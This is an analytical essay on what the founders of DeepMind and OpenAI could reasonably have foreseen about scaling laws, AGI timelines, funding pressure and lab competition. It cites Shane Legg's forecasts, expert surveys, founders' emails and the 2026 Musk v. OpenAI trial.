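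In a conference talk in December 2014, a year before he became OpenAI's research director, Sutskever told his audience that success was guaranteed if they trained a very big network on a big enough dataset. He was talking about tasks such as translation, for which people had plenty of examples of correct answers. Even so, of all OpenAI's founders, he would find it hardest to claim that the value of scale surprised him.

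AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is limited evidence against OpenAI's founders. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months after OpenAI's launch. It had beaten the European champion in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the win secret until January 2016. AlphaGo therefore can't count against the decision to found OpenAI, unless somebody at DeepMind had told the founders about it. It also combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, so a sceptic could have attributed much of its success to clever design rather than scale.

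### When the curves appeared

On 8 December 2015, three days before OpenAI's launch, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Speech 2*, a paper about a system that transcribes English and Mandarin. One of them was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They trained the same network on increasing shares of about 12,000 hours of English recordings and reported that errors fell by about 40% each time the amount of training data increased tenfold.

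This is a power law, which means that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by another fixed factor. Suppose a system trained on 1,000 hours gets 10% of words wrong. With 10,000 hours it gets 6% wrong, and with 100,000 hours 3.6%. The gains continue, but each takes ten times as much data as the last. Halving the errors takes about 23 times as much data.

The real results were less regular. Errors fell by 53% when the recordings increased from 120 to 1,200 hours, but only by 39% when they increased to 12,000. A reader in December 2015 could have interpreted this as a noisy power law or as a curve starting to flatten. The results also covered only one task.

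Two years later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues, also at Baidu, tested whether the pattern was general (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large samples, work that would have taken a single graphics processor about 50 years. They found power laws in all four areas. Better network designs reduced the errors but didn't make the curves steeper.

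In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues described it as "widely believed" that larger models with more data should be more accurate, which supports the view that people could have predicted this much earlier. But they also wrote that the field had not yet concluded that power laws should hold across most of deep learning. If that was still unsettled then, it would be unreasonable to expect Brockman or Altman to have known it in 2015.

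Theorists had been deriving power laws for learning since the early 1990s, but their curves were much steeper than those later measured. In a typical theoretical result, four times as much data halves the errors. On the curve that Hestness and colleagues measured for German-to-English translation, halving the errors takes about 225 times as much data. A founder who had carefully studied the theory in 2010 would therefore have expected progress to need much less data than it did.

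A curve is most useful to a lab if it shows how well a particular model will do before anyone trains it. According to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), the earlier studies had shown that power laws existed without providing a way to do this. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then provided one for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. They worked mostly at OpenAI, and they measured a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. If L is the loss and N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), then with enough data

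L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. For computing power, the exponent is about −0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing.

With a curve like this, a lab can train some small models, extend the line, and tell an investor roughly what loss a given budget will achieve. Otherwise, it has to rely on intuition when deciding whether to train a model 100 times larger than any before it. The curve predicts little besides loss. Kaplan and colleagues didn't know whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and they had no good theory of why their formulas worked. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear.

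The founders can therefore say truthfully that nobody knew these curves when they acted. Whether that excuses them depends on what they are blamed for. In *Hughes*, it was enough for liability that burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. Similarly, a founder could have realised without an exponent that bigger systems would probably be better, or that a rival with more computers might get ahead, but would have needed one, or something like it, to predict how much money the labs would want.

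### Legg's forecasts

Researchers could believe in scale without believing that it would lead to AGI. Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist and one of the researchers behind *Deep Speech 2*, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Halving a speech recogniser's mistakes doesn't obviously bring it any closer to doing a scientist's job.

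Legg did expect AGI soon. In his December 2009 post he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he repeated the forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of later dates, with the same mean and most likely year. He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

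Legg had described where this might lead a few weeks before the 2009 post, in a talk to about 50 people in London on Halloween. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) reported his last slide. Legg suggested that by the early 2020s, many research groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results and be given access to the largest supercomputers, but there would still be no practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

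Enough time has passed to check most of this.

| What Legg forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers perform 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020 | The American machine Frontier officially reached this speed in 2022 |
| A proto-AGI by the end of 2019 | Separate programs had most of the abilities by then. DeepMind's Gato combined vision, language and control of a robot arm in 2022, but not hearing |
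| Many groups working on brain-like AGI by the early 2020s | Many groups were working on AGI, using neural networks that resemble the brain only loosely |
| No practical theory of safe AGI by the early 2020s | Correct, and Legg himself still regarded the problem as unsolved in 2023 |
| Human-level AGI, most likely in 2025 and on average in 2028 | Too early to say |

This is a good record for forecasts made eight or more years ahead. Two of them were only two or three years late, although Gato was built by a forecaster's own company, which partly fulfilled his forecast for him. Legg's forecast for AGI itself is hard to score. A log-normal distribution with that mean and mode has its median around 2027, so in October 2026 about half of his probability was still on later dates.

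Legg's confidence is harder to defend than his dates. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk, asked how he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when equally knowledgeable people disagreed, including the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." He said that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had estimates similar to his, but admitted that his choice of people to ask was probably biased.

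Legg's predicted date for AGI also barely changed. He told TIME in 2023 that he had first reached it more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Almost none of the evidence in this section existed then. If AGI arrives in 2028, Legg will deserve a lot of credit, but it would still be more accurate to say that in 2010 he strongly believed his prediction than that he knew it was right.

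### The bill that nobody expected

Legg was less accurate about how AGI would come about, which matters more for the race. He wrote in 2009 that computer power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He hoped that some would come from neuroscience, and that within ten years new kinds of learning program would perform the functions of the brain's cortex.

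If Legg had been right, a small team with the right idea might have built AGI on hardware that other people had already paid for. He did think more computing power would help researchers find algorithms and let them use less efficient ones, and the supercomputers in his Halloween talk show that he expected scale to matter at the end. But he seems to have expected those machines to exist anyway, without AI labs having to raise billions of dollars to build them.

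Common practice in 2015 gave little reason to expect that AI research would need billions of dollars. Baidu's researchers trained *Deep Speech 2*, one of the best speech recognition systems of the time, on 8 or 16 graphics cards that sold for about $1,000 each. By 2020, Kaplan and colleagues were extrapolating their scaling curves to training runs that would need roughly ten thousand times as much computing as *Deep Speech 2*, or more. In December 2015, Brockman and Sutskever's plan to spend only a small part of $1 billion over the next few years would have seemed generous. But OpenAI's leaders were soon estimating that they would need billions.

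Muehlhauser quoted the Berkeley AI scientist Stuart Russell, who had pointed out that AI had recently become good enough for small improvements to be worth large sums of money. Russell thought industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. This made much bigger budgets foreseeable by 2015, but it didn't show that most of the money would go on computers, or that one lab might need billions.

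### What other experts expected

Several surveys asked AI researchers when they expected human-level AI. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed experts at the AGI-09 conference in 2009, according to Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom later surveyed four groups, including the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, and published the results in 2014. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers more widely.

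The medians for AGI-09 and for Müller and Bostrom's combined groups come from *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, and those for the most-cited scientists come from Muehlhauser. The 2016 figure follows from a comparison of that survey with a later one in *Timeline of AI timelines*. Legg's row comes from a 2011 interview with him.

| Who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
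| Experts at AGI-09 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Legg, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited scientists | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | – | about 2061 | – |

Legg's midpoint was 12 years earlier than the AGI enthusiasts' at AGI-09 and 22 years earlier than the most-cited scientists'. But those scientists still typically gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024. Under the Hand formula, a 10% chance of a possible catastrophe within about a decade is far too large to ignore. A founder who says that experts thought AGI was impossible is therefore wrong about the experts who were surveyed.

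These numbers may be unreliable, though. People who reply to a survey about AGI may be more interested in it than those who don't. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compared AGI researchers with other AI researchers and estimated that optimism among people who choose the field could plausibly shift the median by a few decades. In a 2006 poll at the AI@50 conference, 82% of respondents said that human-level AI was more than 50 years away or would never happen, but many of them were probably not AI experts.

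The answers also depended on the wording. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but put the automation of all human jobs about 120 years away. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why people would keep any jobs for another 75 years. Many respondents had probably never thought hard about either question.

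Individual researchers disagreed even more. In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel asked experts by what year they would give a 50% chance of AI as good as humans at science and engineering. Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher, said 2020, while Kevin Korb, who taught AI at Monash University in Australia, said 2200.

The best-known sceptics mostly doubted the progress in software and brain science that Legg was counting on. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 2011 article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought Kurzweil was wrong about how fast both fields were moving. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blogger's reply to Legg, argued that human intelligence isn't algorithmic at all, so researchers would have nothing to copy. Labs have since made so much progress with large neural networks, without understanding the brain, that the brain matters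 less, though this hasn't proved these critics wrong about it.

Muehlhauser's conclusion may be the best guide to what a careful, well-informed person thought at the time. He had followed AI forecasting closely since 2011, and he gave a 70% chance that human-level AI was between 10 and 120 years away. He found it slightly interesting that the experts agreed with simple extrapolations of computing power, but he suspected that many of them had taken their dates from Moravec and Kurzweil, in which case their survey answers were not fully independent.

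In 2026, experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ by decades. Legg now separates minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can, from full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. That distinction makes his old forecast easier to fulfil. When AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers in 2022, their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was about 2059.

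Critics who say the founders should have known that scaling would produce AGI expect them to have known something that is still uncertain. The critics have a better case if they say only that the founders should have seen a real chance of it.

### Who can plead ignorance

Judged by what he believed, Legg can hardly plead ignorance. He expected AGI within about 20 years, feared that nobody would know how to make it safe, and helped to found DeepMind the following year. Hassabis and Suleyman left fewer forecasts from that time, but they can't easily say they had never heard Legg's, because his post was public and he told TIME that he often raised the timing and risks of AGI with job applicants to see how they would react. Sutskever at OpenAI is in a similar position on the value of scale, though his published work doesn't show that he had a date for AGI in mind.

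Reasonable inquiry would have shown the other founders that some well-informed people considered AGI a real possibility within a few decades, and that the organisations with the most data and computers might have an advantage. In 2010, a few days of reading would have turned up Banko and Brill, the Google researchers' article and the AGI-09 survey. In 2015, it would also have turned up ImageNet and Müller and Bostrom's survey. This evidence would not have proved that AGI was close.

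The prevailing expert view is a much better excuse for other people in the field than for the founders. A professor might have published an improvement to neural networks in 2010 that OpenAI later used on an enormous scale. He probably thought AGI was many decades away, as did most of his colleagues, and he had little reason to check because he wasn't trying to build it. The founders can't use the same excuse, because AGI was their goal.

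Critics can't fairly expect the founders to have known more than the best-informed people of the time. Muehlhauser, who knew the forecasts as well as anyone, couldn't narrow the date of AGI to within a century, and no one showed that scaling curves held across many tasks until two years after OpenAI's launch. The founders should have known that scale would probably help and that AGI might follow. Critics who say they should also have known how much it would cost need evidence from outside the research on scaling.

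## What could be predicted about commercial pressure

Nobody in 2015 could estimate the cost of AGI from a scaling curve, but the founders of an ambitious project can still ask who will fund it and what the funders will want in return. The founders of both labs asked these questions, and they were much better at predicting how money might affect a lab than how much of it they would need.

### DeepMind and its buyer

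DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, took venture capital from the start. A venture fund has to return money to its own investors, usually within about ten years, so it needs each company it backs to find a buyer or list its shares. DeepMind had nothing to sell in 2010. Anyone who knew how venture funds work could have predicted that the company would soon have to earn money or be sold.

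The terms of the 2014 sale are the best evidence that the founders saw commercial pressure as a danger. They asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology, and Google agreed. They would hardly have bargained for one if they had thought Google's commercial interests were harmless.

The ethics board that Google agreed to when it bought DeepMind achieved little. Google never published the members' names, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015, with Musk attending. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Most of this happened too late to count against the founders. In January 2014 they could have foreseen that a board set up by an owner needs the owner's cooperation, but not that Google would lose interest after one meeting. They might have held out for stronger protection, though it is unclear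 what Google would have accepted.

The sale also freed DeepMind from having to find investors. In a January 2018 email, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces, Karpathy put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million, not counting computing. Google's parent company made a profit of about $20 billion that year, so he thought it could easily afford this. But Google had its own commercial reasons for wanting better AI, so the sale removed only one kind of commercial pressure.

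### The billion dollars

OpenAI's founders tried to keep investors out. When Altman first suggested the project to Musk, in a May 2015 email about getting to AGI before Google, he already had "some sort of nonprofit" in mind. A month later he proposed that a foundation should own the technology. The researchers would get shares in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he ran, so they could get rich without their wealth depending on what they built. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

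These private plans fit the public promise of research free from financial obligations, so that promise wasn't merely advertising. The founders evidently thought at the time that a need for profit could distort an AGI lab's decisions.

The founders thought much less carefully about the amount of money. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. So the founders chose the $1 billion figure in the launch announcement at least partly for how it would sound, and not because anyone had calculated what AGI would cost.

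The nonprofit received only about a quarter of the pledge. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) reported $137 million in total cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. Amazon gave $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft and Google gave at least $50 million each, bringing the total, including cash, to about $240 million.

Musk complained about the other donors when he met Brockman in November 2017. Brockman's notes, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk saying that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash, and that people whose names were on the website hadn't contributed.

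Altman and Brockman had a written promise from a donor who could afford to keep it, so they could reasonably expect much more money than they got. But an emailed promise isn't a contract, and any charity that depends on one donor has to consider what happens if he changes his mind.

Their plan made sense if researchers were going to be the main expense. A lab that employs 50 people at an average cost of $500,000 a year spends $25 million annually, so $100 million would last four years and $1 billion would last forty. The founders knew that good researchers were expensive. They had offered the founding staff $175,000 each and raised this by $100,000 the day after the launch, to help them resist rival offers. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one of those staff, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Even at that price, 50 researchers would cost about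 $63 million a year, which is a lot for a charity but far less than billions.

The plan depended on computing staying fairly cheap, and Sutskever seems to have believed that it would. In the same month he told Musk that AI lacked "key ideas", which come from top people, and that massive computer clusters "play a less important role". Because he wrote this in private, two months after the launch and with no lawsuit to prepare for, it is much better evidence of what he thought in December 2015 than anything OpenAI published in 2024.

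### From donors to investors

OpenAI and Musk released these emails while fighting each other in court, so both had reason to choose the ones that helped them. Somebody may have raised a worry that doesn't appear in them. But the emails are dated, which matters because the founders' plans changed quickly.

| Date | What happened | Does it show what the founders knew at the launch? |
|---|---|---|
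| June 2015 | Altman proposes a foundation that owns the technology | Yes |
| 20 November 2015 | Altman plans a nonprofit; Musk suggests an ordinary company alongside one | Yes |
| 22 November 2015 | Musk proposes announcing $1 billion instead of $100 million | Yes |
| February 2016 | Sutskever ranks ideas above computing clusters | Indirectly |
| September 2016 | Microsoft offers cheap computing in return for publicity | Indirectly |
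| June 2017 | Sutskever says that competitive labs need far larger clusters | No, it postdates 2016 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever estimates that AGI will need up to $10 billion of hardware; Brockman proposes a for-profit from 2018 | No, it postdates 2016 |
| January 2018 | Karpathy doubts that OpenAI's funding model can compete with Google | No, it postdates 2016 |
| March 2018 | Altman works on a scheme that would cap investors' returns at 50 times their money | No, it postdates 2016 |
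| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company | No, it postdates 2016 |

*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) cites Musk's suggestion of November 2015 as proof that he had questioned the nonprofit from the beginning. He had, but the reason he gave was that paying people with a nonprofit salary and Y Combinator stock muddled their incentives, and he didn't mention a shortage of money. Two days later he promised to cover whatever part of a billion dollars others didn't provide, so the suggestion is weak evidence that he expected OpenAI to need investors.

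Microsoft's offer to OpenAI shows how quickly a supplier can start asking for favours. Microsoft proposed to supply $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would try out Microsoft's software and "evangelize" it to other developers. Musk said the terms made him nauseous, and Altman had disliked them too. Within days Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed to let either side leave at any time. The founders had noticed commercial pressure and successfully pushed back, which may have made them too confident that they could do so again.

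The changes in 2017 were mostly technical. Sutskever explained in June that until recently, a large cluster had let a lab run more experiments at once but couldn't make a single big experiment much faster, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, and he estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked for 5,000 graphics processors in place of OpenAI's 600. Buying them would cost at most $12 million, which donors could afford. But he expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially, and thought AGI could ultimately cost up to $10 billion.

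This is a good defence for the founders on the amount of money needed. If they needed billions because of methods that researchers developed after the launch, more diligence in 2015 would not have revealed the need. By November 2017, Brockman was writing that OpenAI might need up to $150 million for 2018 alone, more than donors ever gave the nonprofit in cash. Musk told him that when donors saw the $10 billion figure "they're going to run to the hills".

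OpenAI says it discovered in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. The earliest released emails that support this are from June and July of that year, so the earlier date depends on what people remembered seven years later.

The decision to bring in investors was also slower than it looks in a simple timeline. Brockman reported on 13 July 2017 that he, Sutskever and Musk all thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. They then negotiated for about six weeks over a for-profit company. The talks collapsed in September because Musk wanted more control than the others would accept. Altman then wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In November, Brockman wrote in his notes that he and Sutskever really wanted a b-corp, a company with a social mission. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.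 By late March, Altman was designing capped returns for four or five large corporations.

During the failed talks, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions". They had nearly given Musk a route to sole control of AGI because their own shares seemed good enough. OpenAI hadn't yet taken any money from investors. If the possibility of equity could affect two people who had deliberately joined a nonprofit, billions in real investment would very likely change a lab's priorities. But they learned this about themselves in 2017, and it would be unfair to assume that they knew it when they started.

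In the January 2018 email, Karpathy warned that building a product would take attention away from research, and that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". By OpenAI's own account, it raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and by 2020 it had to show that it could earn revenue in order to raise more, so it built its first product. Its founders had hoped in 2015 to avoid this sequence.

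### What the precedents suggested

Besides DeepMind, Google bought a small AI company in 2013 that Sutskever had formed with Hinton and Krizhevsky after their success at ImageNet. Anyone planning a new lab in 2015 should have expected large companies to want to hire its people or buy the whole organisation.

A nonprofit was a sensible response to that history, since it has no shares for a company like Google to buy. But that also means it can't sell shares when it runs short of money. The founders had ruled out a sale like DeepMind's without deciding how else they would pay for a much larger lab.

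Some nonprofits had already turned commercial. Several American health insurers in the Blue Cross network converted to for-profit companies in the 1990s and 2000s, often arguing that they needed capital to compete. Couchsurfing, which helps travellers find free places to stay, gave up its nonprofit structure in 2011 and took money from venture investors. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, set up a taxable company in 2005 but kept all the shares, and most of its income came from a search deal with Google.

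When Musk proposed to lead OpenAI's for-profit in 2017, its leaders asked people who had worked with him for references. According to OpenAI, one of them pointed out that his plans for Mars had begun as a philanthropic project and grown into a commercial one. People could have noticed this before 2017, because Musk had founded SpaceX in 2002.

A careful founder in 2015 would also have found plenty of charities that had stayed charities, as most do. The Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen had founded a year earlier, was a nonprofit with one very rich donor. Conversions are easier to remember today because OpenAI went through one. A fair reader of the precedents in 2015 would probably have thought OpenAI was likely to stay a nonprofit, with a substantial risk that it wouldn't if its costs grew much faster than its donations.

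At least one newspaper noticed a conflict immediately. Electronic Design's *Technologists commit $1 billion to nonprofit OpenAI* quoted the Wall Street Journal as saying that several funders had business interests in developing AI, and that it was unclear how OpenAI's work would fit with their commercial priorities. The donors included Amazon's cloud-computing business and the Indian technology company Infosys. A reporter could see this problem from a press release, so the founders could see it too.

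This suggests an easy precaution, though it doesn't show that the founders should have refused to start OpenAI. They could have agreed in advance what to do if donations weren't enough, including whether to shrink the lab, join a larger company or take investors, and who would have the final say. The released emails from 2015 contain no such plan. Two years later the founders had to come up with one while arguing with their largest donor, who, by OpenAI's account, was withholding money. Another donor, Reid Hoffman, had to cover salaries.

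### What the jury decided about Musk

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of enriching themselves and betraying the charity he had given $38 million. Microsoft was also a defendant. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, AP reported.

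The jurors never decided whether anyone had broken a promise to Musk. The verdict form began with the time limit (MLex, *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI*, 2026), and the jury went no further than that issue (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. August 2021 was the key date for the charitable trust claim. He testified that he realised what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. According to The Ringer (2026), his old tweets and emails suggest that he realised earlier. In September 2017, for instance, he complained of being a fool who was providing free funding for a start-up.

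Reports differ on what the jury found. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026) took the verdict to mean that Musk "knew or should have known with reasonable diligence" that he could sue. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* likewise said OpenAI had to prove that he knew, or reasonably should have known, about its for-profit direction before 5 August 2021. But FindLaw reported that the jury thought he actually knew. The "knew or should have known" test is the usual one in California, where the limitations period generally starts once someone has reason to discover a wrong. A jury that applies this test can rule against a plaintiff without deciding whether he knew or should have known.

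Noticing that something has happened is much easier than predicting it, so this verdict gives critics of the founders little support, even though it appears to use their own phrase. Suppose a woman buys a house in 2015, and a brown stain spreads across her bedroom ceiling in 2019. By 2021 she should have known that the roof leaked, but it doesn't follow that she should have predicted the leak when she bought the house.

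By August 2021 Musk had plenty of warning signs. OpenAI had sent him an advance copy of its capped-profit announcement in 2019, and Microsoft had since invested $1 billion. None of this had happened in December 2015, when OpenAI was founded. The jurors were also considering when Musk had reason to discover a wrong against a charity he had funded, whereas the founders' critics ask what several people should have predicted about a danger to everyone.

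Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). That summer, Musk's company xAI appealed to the same court in a separate case, which accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). Even if Musk wins a new trial, it will be about promises and money, and the jurors won't have to decide what anyone could have foreseen when OpenAI launched.

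### Who should have known about the money

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI knew that commercial interests could push AGI research in a bad direction. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board, and OpenAI's chose a nonprofit. The surviving documents don't show that, before 2017, any of them expected a lab to need billions of dollars.

With reasonable inquiry, DeepMind's founders would have learned in 2010 that venture capital usually leads to a sale or a search for revenue. OpenAI's founders would have learned in 2015 that pledges often fall short, that companies expect something in return for providing computing, and that Google buys promising labs. That made dependence on investors reasonably foreseeable, but it wasn't enough to predict a bill for $10 billion.

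Expert surveys from the time are little help in judging whether the founders should have foreseen the cost of human-level AI, because they covered when it would arrive, not how much it would cost. Most researchers would probably have underestimated the cost too, which helps to excuse the founders for underestimating it, but not for having no plan in case the donors didn't pay.

The best-informed people might have known a little more. Google was already using its own AI chips in its data centres in 2015, though it didn't announce them until May 2016, so some of its engineers had an unusually good idea of where computing was heading. Sutskever, who had just left Google, was as well placed as almost any outsider to see this. He still thought computing clusters mattered less than ideas, and it would be unreasonable to blame Altman or Brockman for failing to correct him.

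Musk has less of an excuse regarding the donations, because he had proposed the billion-dollar figure and promised to cover any shortfall himself.

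## What could be predicted about competition between labs

OpenAI's founders saw Google as a rival before they started the lab. On 25 May 2015, in the email that first proposed the project, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* both reproduce the email from the court record, with matching wording.

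People can disagree about whether that was a good reason to start a lab. But Altman named a rival, so nobody needs to argue that he should have foreseen rivals.

The founders could have expected other labs without expecting their own lab to make the others hurry, and they could have expected everyone to hurry without expecting anyone to become careless. Similarly, a man who opens a petrol station across the road from an existing one expects a competitor, but he may not expect to start a price war. Even if he does, he may not foresee that both stations will save money by skipping safety checks on their tanks. Critics worry most about the carelessness, and of the three predictions it is the hardest to find in what the founders wrote.

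### What OpenAI's founders wrote about DeepMind

In June 2015 Altman sent Musk an outline for the lab, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The lab would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which Altman thought was the safest kind of future, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". He also planned to release a public letter about regulating AI, but only once the lab was under way. The accompanying message would say that, now the project had begun, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk agreed to everything. So both men thought AI might need outside constraints and were willing to start the lab first.

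By October they were discussing a Safety Board, with themselves as its first two members. Altman doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would donate, because Facebook had its own AI lab, according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits. In November Brockman told Musk that he hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. He added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution.

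The neutrality ended on launch day. About two hours before the announcement, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill it. DeepMind staff were already cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. That afternoon Musk congratulated the new staff at OpenAI and told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

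The founders therefore knew before they announced OpenAI that DeepMind would fight back. Hindsight can make this seem more significant than it was. Technology companies often poach each other's staff without becoming reckless, and if OpenAI had closed in 2017, these emails would look like ordinary start-up bravado.

On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk. The copy in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* hides his name, but the one in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows it. He warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and "may increase the risk to the world", and he linked to an essay by Scott Alexander that made the same argument. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. In Sutskever's summary of the worry, if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has a lot of hardware. He thought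 sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment, but that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, and Musk replied "Yup."

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director understood that a careless competitor might win. He didn't mention that competition could make OpenAI careless too.

Musk's emails that February come closest to describing a race. He thought the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. These emails postdate the launch, so they are only indirect evidence of what he expected in December. But his fear of DeepMind wasn't new. According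 to *The control key* (2023), he had put $5 million into the company to monitor it.

The founders also had a theory about why another lab would help. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact checker, explaining that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. A month later Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI. The idea was there from the start, although Musk used the word "counterweight" only in a later email, when he wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes that email.

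Fear of a monopoly is a reason to found another lab, while fear that competing labs will cut corners is a reason not to. In the released emails from 2015 and 2016, the founders repeatedly discuss monopoly and barely mention cutting corners. This is weaker evidence that they overlooked the second risk than it seems, because the emails came out through a lawsuit about promises and money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge made it clear early in the trial that she didn't want a debate over AI's dangers. The lawyers therefore had little reason to look for a conversation about safety standards slipping.

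### What DeepMind's founders hoped for

Legg expected competition before DeepMind existed. In his 2009 Halloween talk, he predicted that many research groups would be working on AGI by the early 2020s. Wood, who reported the talk, wrote at the time that shifting researchers towards safety would be very hard because they worked independently in many parts of the world.

*2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a blog post from that August in which Legg discussed how to fund AGI safely. He had the impression that the institute now called MIRI would trust only a single, centrally coordinated project, and he thought that backing only one project would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, drop the ones that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team started making serious progress, the priority would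 be to make its design as safe as possible.

Under that plan, the leading team could slow down without being overtaken, because the same parent organization would control its competitors too. A year later Legg helped found an ordinary company, which had no control over its competitors.

Hassabis seems to have wanted something more centralised. *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says Hassabis thought a "singleton", one project without serious competitors, offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project. This account, taken from extracts in *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, is weaker evidence than a dated email because Mallaby says only that the idea came up periodically in conversation, and he was still interviewing Hassabis in 2023, when a plan for one calm project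 would have looked wiser than it did in 2010.

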